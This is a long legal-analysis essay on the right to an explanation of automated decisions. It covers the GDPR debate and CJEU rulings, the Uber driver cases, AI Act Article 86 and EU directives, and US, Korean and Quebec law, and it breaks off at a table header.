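In *Binary Governance* (2019), the law professor Margot Kaminski sorted the reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions into three groups. Some concern dignity, since a system that reduces a person to data treats them as an object. Others concern legitimacy, since a decision-maker should be able to show that it acted on acceptable grounds. The rest are practical, such as catching errors and discrimination. Kaminski thought individual rights could not achieve the practical aims without oversight of whole systems, and that this oversight would be weaker if individuals could not raise objections. For example, an applicant who finds a stranger's missed payment on their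 file has also found a fault in the bank's record-keeping that an auditor might want to know about.

### What the GDPR provides

European lawmakers worried about automated decisions long before machine learning became common. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 turned it into a general right, which the GDPR has carried forward since May 2018 in wording spread over four articles and a recital.

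| Provision | When it operates | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When the controller collects data from the person | "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 14 | Normally within a month, when the controller gets the data from someone else | The same |
| Article 15 | When the person asks for access to their data | The same |
| Article 22(1) | When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" |
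| Article 22(3) | When the controller relies on a contract or on consent to decide automatically | Rights to "human intervention" and "to contest the decision" |
| Recital 71 | As guidance on the safeguards | "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Articles 13 to 15 also require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to describe its significance and "envisaged consequences". Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It covers the loan applicant, since recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. According to Rijo, regulators have read "solely" in Article 22 to include decisions that a human rubber-stamps.

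The word "explanation" appears in the recital but in none of these articles. The dispute started there, because recitals only guide interpretation.

### The argument over whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman drew their "right to explanation" from the phrase about the logic involved. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They thought people were using "right to explanation" for several different things, and drew two distinctions to separate them.

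One distinction was about content. An explanation of *system functionality* covers the system's general logic, such as its criteria and model structure, while an explanation of a *specific decision* covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as the weight each feature carried. The other distinction was about timing, since a controller can explain before a decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Before the decision, a controller can explain only system functionality, because there is no result yet. The bank could tell every applicant at the outset that it looks at income, missed payments and time at address, but it could tell this applicant only afterwards that two missed payments had subtracted 1.6.

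Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR guaranteed only the general account, which they called a "right to be informed". They took the possible legal sources in turn:

- Recital 71 did describe an explanation after the decision, but it was not binding. The European Parliament had voted in 2014 to put the same right in the article itself, and the final text left it out. To Wachter and colleagues this suggested a deliberate choice.
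- Articles 13 and 14 operated when a controller obtained the data, normally before any decision.
- Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can use it at any time. But its wording matched that of the other two articles, and "envisaged" consequences are ones that still lie ahead. So they read it as giving the same general information later.

They recommended that lawmakers add a right to explanation to Article 22, and warned that people who believed they already had this right would be disappointed.

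Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), giving more weight to the word "meaningful". They argued that the information has to mean something to the person who receives it and should at least let that person exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. Someone who has the bank's complete formula and their own three figures can work out their own result, so a full account of the system already contains an account of the decision.

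This reply works well for the loan formula but less well for a large neural network. The bank could describe a network's purpose, inputs and general behaviour without enabling anyone to derive a particular score, and disclosing the weights would not make the score understandable either. Selbst and Powles were therefore right that the categories overlap, but a controller with a complicated model could still explain the model in general terms while withholding, or not knowing, the explanation for a particular score.

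In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé read all the provisions together and proposed a standard of "legibility", which combines openness with comprehensibility. Under this standard, the controller should make both the architecture of an algorithm and its implementation in a particular setting understandable. For the bank, this would include the score, the cutoff of zero and what happens to an application below it. Malgieri and Comandé also opposed letting companies escape Article 22 by adding a person with only a nominal role.

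Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), thought that the argument about one word had drawn attention away from the wider system of duties in the GDPR. Kaminski reads the right to contest a decision as implying a right to enough information to contest it. Unlike an argument from recital 71 alone, this reading rests on a binding article. The disagreement was about how a court should read identical words in three articles. Wachter and colleagues expected the words to mean the same thing in each article, while their critics expected the meaning to depend on what the person needed the information for. For example, a person who invokes Article 15 after a refusal needs information that a person filling in a form does not.

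### Whose decision is a credit score?

The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation binds national courts, first had to decide who must give the explanation. Its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned Germany's best-known credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the person asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and outlined its method but would not name the individual factors or their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions that its customers then made.

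The Court saw that this division of labour could leave people with no one to ask for an explanation. A bank that buys a score makes the decision without knowing how the bureau calculated the score, and the bureau could say that it had decided nothing. So the Court held that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means a controller must qualify for an exception from the start rather than wait for someone to object.

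In the loan example, if the bank bought the applicant's score of −1.0 from a bureau and refused everyone below zero, the bureau would have made the decision under Article 22, and the applicant could demand an explanation from the bureau. The ruling is less clear about a bank whose staff approve one in ten applicants with a negative score. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so a national court would have to look at how the bank used the score in practice.

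SCHUFA did not immediately have to give a new explanation, because the case went back to the German courts. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### The ten-euro phone contract

The question that had divided the academics reached the Court of Justice of the EU in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer the contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. That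 ruling was final, but when the customer tried to enforce it, the enforcing court did not know exactly what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that a controller owes the person an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". From this account, the person should be able to tell what data about them went into the automated decision and what the controller did with it. The words "actually applied" rule out a general description of how credit scoring usually works, so the explanation has to describe what happened to the particular customer's data. The Court linked this duty to the other rights in the GDPR much as Kaminski had, reasoning that people need to understand a decision before they can usefully challenge it.

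Sending the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court also ruled out a detailed description of every step in the process. A controller therefore can't meet this duty by leaving interpretation to the customer. This applies even to the bank's four-number formula. An applicant who is good at arithmetic could use it to work out how the score was produced, but the bank also owes an explanation to applicants who aren't.

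The Court suggested one way to make the account intelligible. It "could in particular be appropriate", in the Court's summary, to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which changed inputs would have reversed the outcome. For the loan applicant, with everything else unchanged, the bank's letter could include these cases:

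| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | −0.2 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 0.6 | Approved |
| Income of €48,000 instead of €28,000 | 0 | Approved |
| Six years at the address instead of one | 0 | Approved |

The first row would save the applicant some trouble. Someone who knew only that two missed payments had lowered the score might spend months getting the stranger's payment removed, then apply again and be refused again. The last row mentions time at address, which the letter in the original example left out. That letter would probably fall short under the 2025 ruling, because the applicant must be able to understand which data the bank used, and time at address is one of the three items.

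This also brings the personal right closer to the collective aims of transparency. One letter still doesn't show that the formula disadvantages tenants as a group, but a tenants' association could collect fifty letters and notice that time at address appears in many of them.

Counterfactuals are only a suggestion, so a controller may find another way to be clear. If it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

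### What remains of the denial

The Court's ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues on the main question. It found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, which they had read as giving only general information. After a decision, a person can now ask how the controller used their own data, and the controller must tell them. For access requests, the distinction between explanations given before and after a decision no longer matters, and the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a specific decision matters much less. "Procedure and principles" still sounds like a description of how the system works in general, but the Court requires the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person.

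Several narrower parts of the denial of the right still hold. Because the Court could base the right on Article 15, it did not make recital 71 binding. Articles 13 and 14 still apply mostly before there is any decision to explain. The duty under Article 15 arises on request, so the bank need not include an explanation with its refusal, and an applicant who doesn't know to ask may not get one. The ruling concerns decisions within Article 22, so an applicant can't count on it for an explanation of the score if a credit officer seriously considers the file and makes up their own mind. The Court also does not require the bank to show that 0.8 was a fair penalty for each missed payment.

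The distinction between general and specific information also remains an issue. The Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation in April 2026 on a draft about the right to explanation, and PPC Land reports that the draft covers this distinction. Controllers still have to decide how much detail about weights a person needs, and the Court's standard of intelligibility gives them some discretion.

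Wachter and Mittelstadt have had some success with another idea. In 2017, they and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which controllers could offer even without a legal duty to do so. The Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles that proposal.

### The drivers' cases

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had been using Article 15 in Amsterdam for years before the Austrian ruling. Some wanted to know why Uber had dismissed them for alleged fraud, and others asked how the apps set fares and assigned rides. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain automated deductions from drivers' earnings but accepted that people at Uber had been involved in the dismissals.

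The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view of human involvement on 4 April 2023. Uber said that staff had reviewed the fraud cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including those about pay and the allocation of rides, and Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because two dismissed drivers had still not received an adequate explanation. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, Uber's drivers had to show that a machine had made the decision before they could argue about the quality of an explanation.

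The largest sanction so far came from another set of complaints, which began in France. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a collective complaint that the French data protection regulator received in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

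The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers when its systems suspected fraud or when customer ratings were low, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL, the authority classed these as automated decisions under Article 22 because no human took part in them and they affected drivers significantly, since a blocked driver can't earn money through the app. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, gives Articles 22 and 13 as the legal grounds. Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022 and has stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

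Uber disputes some of the facts, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that it had never automated permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal may therefore depend on what Uber's staff did, as the Amsterdam dismissal case did.

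The fine is a penalty for unlawful decisions and poor information, and does not explain to any driver why they were suspended. But requests for personal data helped bring about the fine. Sterling reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the French drivers seek data on the algorithmic decisions about their work, which eventually led to the investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation.

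Another organisation has already used individual requests to build a collective claim. WIE International's *UITTREKSEL van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, an extract from a Dutch court summons, alleges that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation violate Article 22. The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to make a preliminary estimate from data obtained through access requests. Oxera calculated that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of drivers in the Dutch dataset, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and the court has yet to test them. But no driver could have produced them from a single file. The personal right supplied the necessary data, whereas the investigators of the Staples prices had to gather theirs by simulating visits to a website.

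### Proposed changes to access and automated decisions

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of digital law. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments that took effect in 2026. It would change Article 12(5), which lets controllers charge for or refuse excessive requests. Controllers could also charge for or refuse a request when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would not change Article 15's wording on "the logic involved".

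The Commission would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also clarify that the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract can apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present the bank has difficulty relying on this exception, because banks long used clerks to grant small loans. Under the proposal that objection would fail, but the applicant could still demand human intervention and contest the refusal.

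The Commission says this increases legal certainty and keeps the existing level of protection, but EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also argued that wider grounds for refusing access requests would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

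The member states have pulled back from parts of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise in March that appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, again words the article as a right but keeps the clarification about contracts. It would also require the controller to show that an access request was made with abusive intent, for example where someone offers to withdraw the request in exchange for a benefit.

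The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That may take a while, because members have tabled many amendments. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 on data protection and electronic privacy alone. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current Articles 12, 15 and 22 continue to apply.

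The change to access requests could matter most to people like the Amsterdam drivers. In 2021, Uber and Ola argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access because the drivers and their union wanted evidence for disputes about working conditions. The district court rejected the argument and held that people do not have to give a reason for wanting their own data. Under the Commission's wording, a company could make the same argument and cite the statute to support it.

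## Explanation rights in current law

Many laws outside the GDPR set a lower threshold for an explanation than the Amsterdam drivers had to meet, and two American statutes from the 1970s apply whether or not the decision-maker uses a computer. The laws also differ in what they require someone to explain. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Degree of automation | Who explains | What the person receives | What the person can do next |
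|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU; start date unsettled) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU; from 20 November 2026) | An assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness, on request | The assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Lender | An account of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Give their view and have the lender review the decision |
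| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 (EU; national laws due by 2 December 2026) | A decision about a platform worker | A system takes or supports the decision | Platform | An explanation and a contact person, plus written reasons for serious decisions | Get a review, then correction or compensation |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusal of credit, or certain worse terms | None needed | Lender | The specific principal reasons | Sue, or complain to a regulator |
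| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | A decision against the person based on a consumer report | None needed | Whoever used the report | The score and its key factors, and the name of the agency | Get a free copy and dispute errors |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado; from 1 January 2027) | An adverse decision on matters such as credit, jobs or housing | Technology materially influences the decision | Deployer | The decision and the part the technology played | Correct data and ask for human review |
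| Automated decision rules (California; from 1 January 2027) | A significant decision, on request | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Business | The purpose, the logic, and the output and its use | Opt out or appeal to a person, depending on the case |
| Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 (South Korea) | An automated decision, on request | Full | Controller | The result, the main criteria and the main types of data | Ask for a review, or refuse some decisions |
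| Private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 (Quebec) | An automated decision, on request | Full | Business | The data used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters | Correct data and put their case to staff who can review the decision |

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to explanation covers decisions that people make with the help of software. The European Commission's *Article 86* applies only to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. A recruiter who reads such a system's ranked list, thinks about it and rejects the fortieth candidate has made a decision of this kind. The GDPR right would probably not help this candidate, because a person made the decision.

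The system must appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 86 excludes one item on the list, which the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The deployer owes the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. How much that covers is disputed. On CERRE's narrow reading, the deployer need not explain the system's output. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, takes a much broader view in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to cover the specific personal data used, how the system used them and how it reached the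 outcome. It argues that the Court of Justice's ruling on the Austrian phone contract should guide the reading of Article 86 too, since the right in that case and the right in Article 86 both concern "meaningful" information and both exist so that people can use their other rights.

BEUC's argument from purpose is good, but its argument from wording is weaker. The GDPR refers to the logic involved in automated decision-making, whereas Article 86 refers to a system's role and a decision's main elements. If staff always follow the score, an explanation of the decision that omits the reasons for the score leaves out nearly everything, so BEUC's reading is hard to reject. But if they also consider an interview and references, a deployer could describe the main elements quite fully while saying little about the model.

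The deployer may also know little about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a typical supply chain, in which the developer of a general-purpose model gives documentation to a software company, which builds a recruitment tool and gives instructions to a personnel department. The rejected applicant has a claim only against the personnel department, whose answer depends on what the software company disclosed. The software company depends in turn on what the developer disclosed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply standardised cards with their explanation methods, which the deployer could use to prepare its own answer.

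Article 86 is weak on enforcement. It sets no deadline, does not oblige deployers to explain anything unless asked, and gives no right to a new decision. BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain without being asked, and to require any deployer that refuses to give written reasons within a short fixed time. A dissatisfied person can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July 2026 amendments, that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission which authority serves as their contact point.

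Finally, under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC concludes that where the GDPR explanation applies, Article 86 does not. According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, the new right can therefore be expected to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions. But where a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 86 may be the only general EU provision that entitles anyone to an explanation.

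### When Article 86 starts to apply

The European Union's AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the classification of high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation does not mention it. It is therefore unclear whether the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since August 2026 or will begin in December 2027.

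A literal reading of the list of postponed provisions supports August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. Legislators named the sections they were postponing, and they amended Articles 77 and 95 but not Article 86, which lies between them. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the amendments do not postpone every duty and that companies must check the date of each one, although it does not discuss Article 86. The recital explaining the delay cites missing technical standards and national authorities, but a bank does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant what part a score played in its decision.

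Some published guides also give the August date, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium). Both are weak evidence for that date, because the manual predates the amendments and the label on artificialintelligenceact.eu may be out of date.

The case for December 2027 starts with the term "high-risk AI system". Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections, classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk and exempts those that pose no significant risk. Until Article 6 applies, a deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 covers none. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also tie Article 86's practical reach to the high-risk date. Someone who favours the earlier date could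 answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which anyone can read, but the list alone doesn't show which systems the exemption removes.

A transitional rule strengthens the case for the later date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. SRD Rechtsanwälte take that date to be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and every system in use today reached the market before then. Article 86 does not cover these systems if they are not yet high-risk, and if they are, Article 111(2) appears to exempt their deployers for now. Either way, the rejected job applicant would have no claim under Article 86 this winter.

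Under the same rule, a bank that installs a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it might never owe an Article 86 explanation, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could still read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital on it concerns product requirements and certification, which have little to do with explaining a decision to the person affected.

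The Commission has not resolved the question in its public guidance. Its consolidated text of Article 86 shows no amendment and no date. One answer in the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the obligations on Annex III systems, without mentioning the right to explanation. Another still uses August 2026 as the cutoff for older systems. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that joint guidelines from the Commission and the EU's data protection regulators on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together could be final by the end of the year. The question remains open, but the better arguments are for December 2027.

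### Credit and platform work in the EU

The delay matters less for consumer loans because lenders now have a more specific duty under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this provision displaces Article 86 for credit scoring.

Article 18(8) applies when the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive treats these entitlements as one right to human intervention, so the person who explains the score works for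 the organisation that can change the result. When a lender rejects an application after an automated assessment, it must also tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the refusal, whereas the GDPR right depends on a request.

This lower threshold removes the dispute that took up much of the drivers' cases. A lender cannot avoid the duty by having a credit officer approve each score, because the assessment still involves automated processing.

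Górski also points to Article 18(3), which limits what a lender may consider. The assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", and the information must be necessary and proportionate. An applicant whose explanation reveals the points for time at address could therefore dispute the use of that information. The bank might reply that people who move frequently default more often. Whether that makes address history an economic circumstance is a legal question, which the applicant can raise only after learning that the formula uses the address.

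The directive does not fully displace Article 86, because it protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van is not a consumer for that loan, but is a natural person whose creditworthiness the bank evaluates. If a credit officer genuinely makes the decision, the plumber may have no right to an explanation under the directive or the GDPR. Article 86 would fill that gap once it applies.

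The Platform Work Directive gives the strongest explanation rights, but only to platform workers. Article 11 entitles them to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, it must send written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it no longer can, pay compensation.

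Article 10 adds that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must still explain a suspension, even though a person made the decision.

Both directives bind governments, and a private person generally can't enforce them against a private company until the state has written them into national law. Platform workers in a country that missed the December deadline may have to wait for that legislation.

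### American adverse action notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976, partly because a lender that has to name its reasons finds it harder to hide a forbidden one. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

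The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires a lender to disclose an actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

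A scoring formula doesn't by itself produce reasons, because somebody has to decide what counts as a low result on each item. Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an American bank used the loan formula, and its narrowly approved customers averaged an income of 26, one missed payment and three years at their address, while all its applicants averaged an income of 45, half a missed payment and eight years.

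| Item | Refused applicant's points | Narrowly approved, average | Gap | All applicants, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.4 | 1.3 | +0.1 | 2.25 | −0.85 |
| Missed payments | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Time at address | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

The applicant fell short of the people who narrowly qualified because of missed payments and, to a lesser extent, time at address. If the bank compares the applicant with everyone instead, time at address becomes the leading reason and income appears on the list. The bank could lawfully send either notice about the same score from the same formula, and both would be true if the reader keeps the unstated comparison in mind.

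Complex models make this choice harder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, addressed them in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender cannot excuse itself by claiming its model is too complicated to explain, and that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if that isn't the real reason. Darapaneni and colleagues record that the Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, while the statutory duty remained.

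The withdrawal leaves lenders' duty to give reasons in place. Congress created that duty, which the circulars only interpreted, and Regulation B still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify them is still in breach. However, the regulator no longer publicly commits itself to this reading, so it may open fewer investigations. Refused applicants can still sue under the Act for actual damages, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

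After a decision based on a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice identifying the agency that supplied the report. If the decision-maker used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the score and the key factors that hurt it. The person can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days. This notice is more useful than a list of reasons to an applicant who suspects that their file includes someone else's missed payment, because it identifies where to send the complaint.

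The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The Court of Justice rejected much the same argument from SCHUFA. American law instead makes the lender responsible for explaining the decision and the agency responsible for the file, which works if the lender understands the score it bought.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

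American federal law covers credit and consumer reports but gives no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rules in two states will partly fill this gap from 1 January 2027.

Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024, SB 24-205, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination through risk programmes and impact assessments. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which concentrates on notice, explanation, correction and review. The new act covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days of an adverse result. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, to the extent that review is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general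 can enforce the act.

California's privacy agency adopted its rules in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law. They apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so their scope is closer to that of the GDPR than to that of Colorado's act. But they define the human involvement that exempts a decision: a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An official who signs off a batch of refusals unread would fail this test. Companies in California can therefore check in advance what a reviewer has to do, whereas the Amsterdam courts had to work this out from the facts of each case.

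On request, a Californian business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output about them, and what part the output played in the decision. It may meet the second requirement by disclosing the parameters behind the output. California requires a fuller explanation than Colorado does, but for fewer decisions. Lending counts as a significant decision, but the refused loan may still not be covered, because the underlying privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That exemption applies to most of a bank's loan file. The applicant would then have to rely on the federal notices.

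### South Korea and Quebec

South Korea has had a general right to explanation since March 2024. Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act lets people request an explanation or review of a decision that a fully automated system has made about them. If the decision significantly affects their rights or duties, they may also refuse it, unless it rests on consent, a contract or a statute. The implementing decree requires a concise and meaningful account of the result, the main types of personal data and the main criteria. For less important decisions, controllers may point to the general criteria that they already have to publish, which means giving a global explanation instead of a local one.

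South Korea, like the EU, has a separate rule for credit. Under the Credit Information Act, people can ask lenders and credit bureaus to explain an automated evaluation, submit information in their favour and demand a recalculation. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers loan screening, which it treats as high-impact AI. Companies that supply or use high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically possible. This qualification allows for models that are too complicated for their users to explain, which the American circulars do not.

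Quebec's section 12.1, in force since September 2023, applies regardless of how important the decision is. A business that makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated means must tell them so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The person must also have a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision. The province's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

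Quebec's legislature required reasons, factors and parameters, which comes close to combining the American list and the European account of logic in one document. The section's weakness is that it covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. A business with a person in the process can argue that it owes nothing under the section, much as Uber argued in Amsterdam.

Many countries have no such right. Darapaneni and colleagues report that public authorities in India must give reasons for their decisions whatever technology they used to make them, and that information officials and courts have ordered agencies to disclose computerised criteria. Private lenders there have only narrower duties, such as keeping the data behind their decisions accurate and following the fair-practice code for credit.

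### Three letters about one loan

The differences are easiest to see in what the bank would have to write to the refused loan applicant.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank could send a very short letter. Using the comparison with narrowly approved customers, it would list "delinquent past credit obligations" and "length of residence". This *list of reasons* need not mention a formula, a computer or the cutoff of zero. The same letter would be enough if a branch manager had decided by instinct, as long as the decision was based on those two points. A list of reasons also doesn't show the applicant how to get a better result. This one omits income, although a salary of €48,000 would have got the loan approved.

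Under Article 86, the bank would give an *account of the system's role*. Suppose the applicant is the plumber, a credit officer made the decision and the article applies. The bank might write that software from an outside company scored the application, that bank policy is to refuse applications scoring below zero unless an officer finds a good reason not to, and that the officer read the file and found none. The main elements of the decision would be the negative score and the missed payments. The plumber would learn from this letter whom to persuade and what might count as a good reason. The bank could write nearly all of it without knowing how the formula works.

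Unlike the other two laws, Article 86 also requires that the system fall under the AI Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A formula whose weights the bank learned from past loans arguably qualifies, but a formula that a manager wrote by hand probably does not, even if the weights are identical.

Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer would receive an *account of the logic*. The bank would have to explain that an applicant's score rises with income and time at the same address, falls sharply with missed payments, and leads to refusal if it is below zero. It would also have to explain the risks of the processing, for example that a payment record may belong to someone else or that the formula may count a recent move as a sign of unreliability. The directive doesn't specify whether the bank must reveal the figure of 0.8 per missed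 payment. The bank could add a counterfactual explanation, as the Court of Justice suggested under the GDPR.

| The applicant's question | List of reasons (US) | Account of role (Article 86) | Account of logic (Article 18(8)) |
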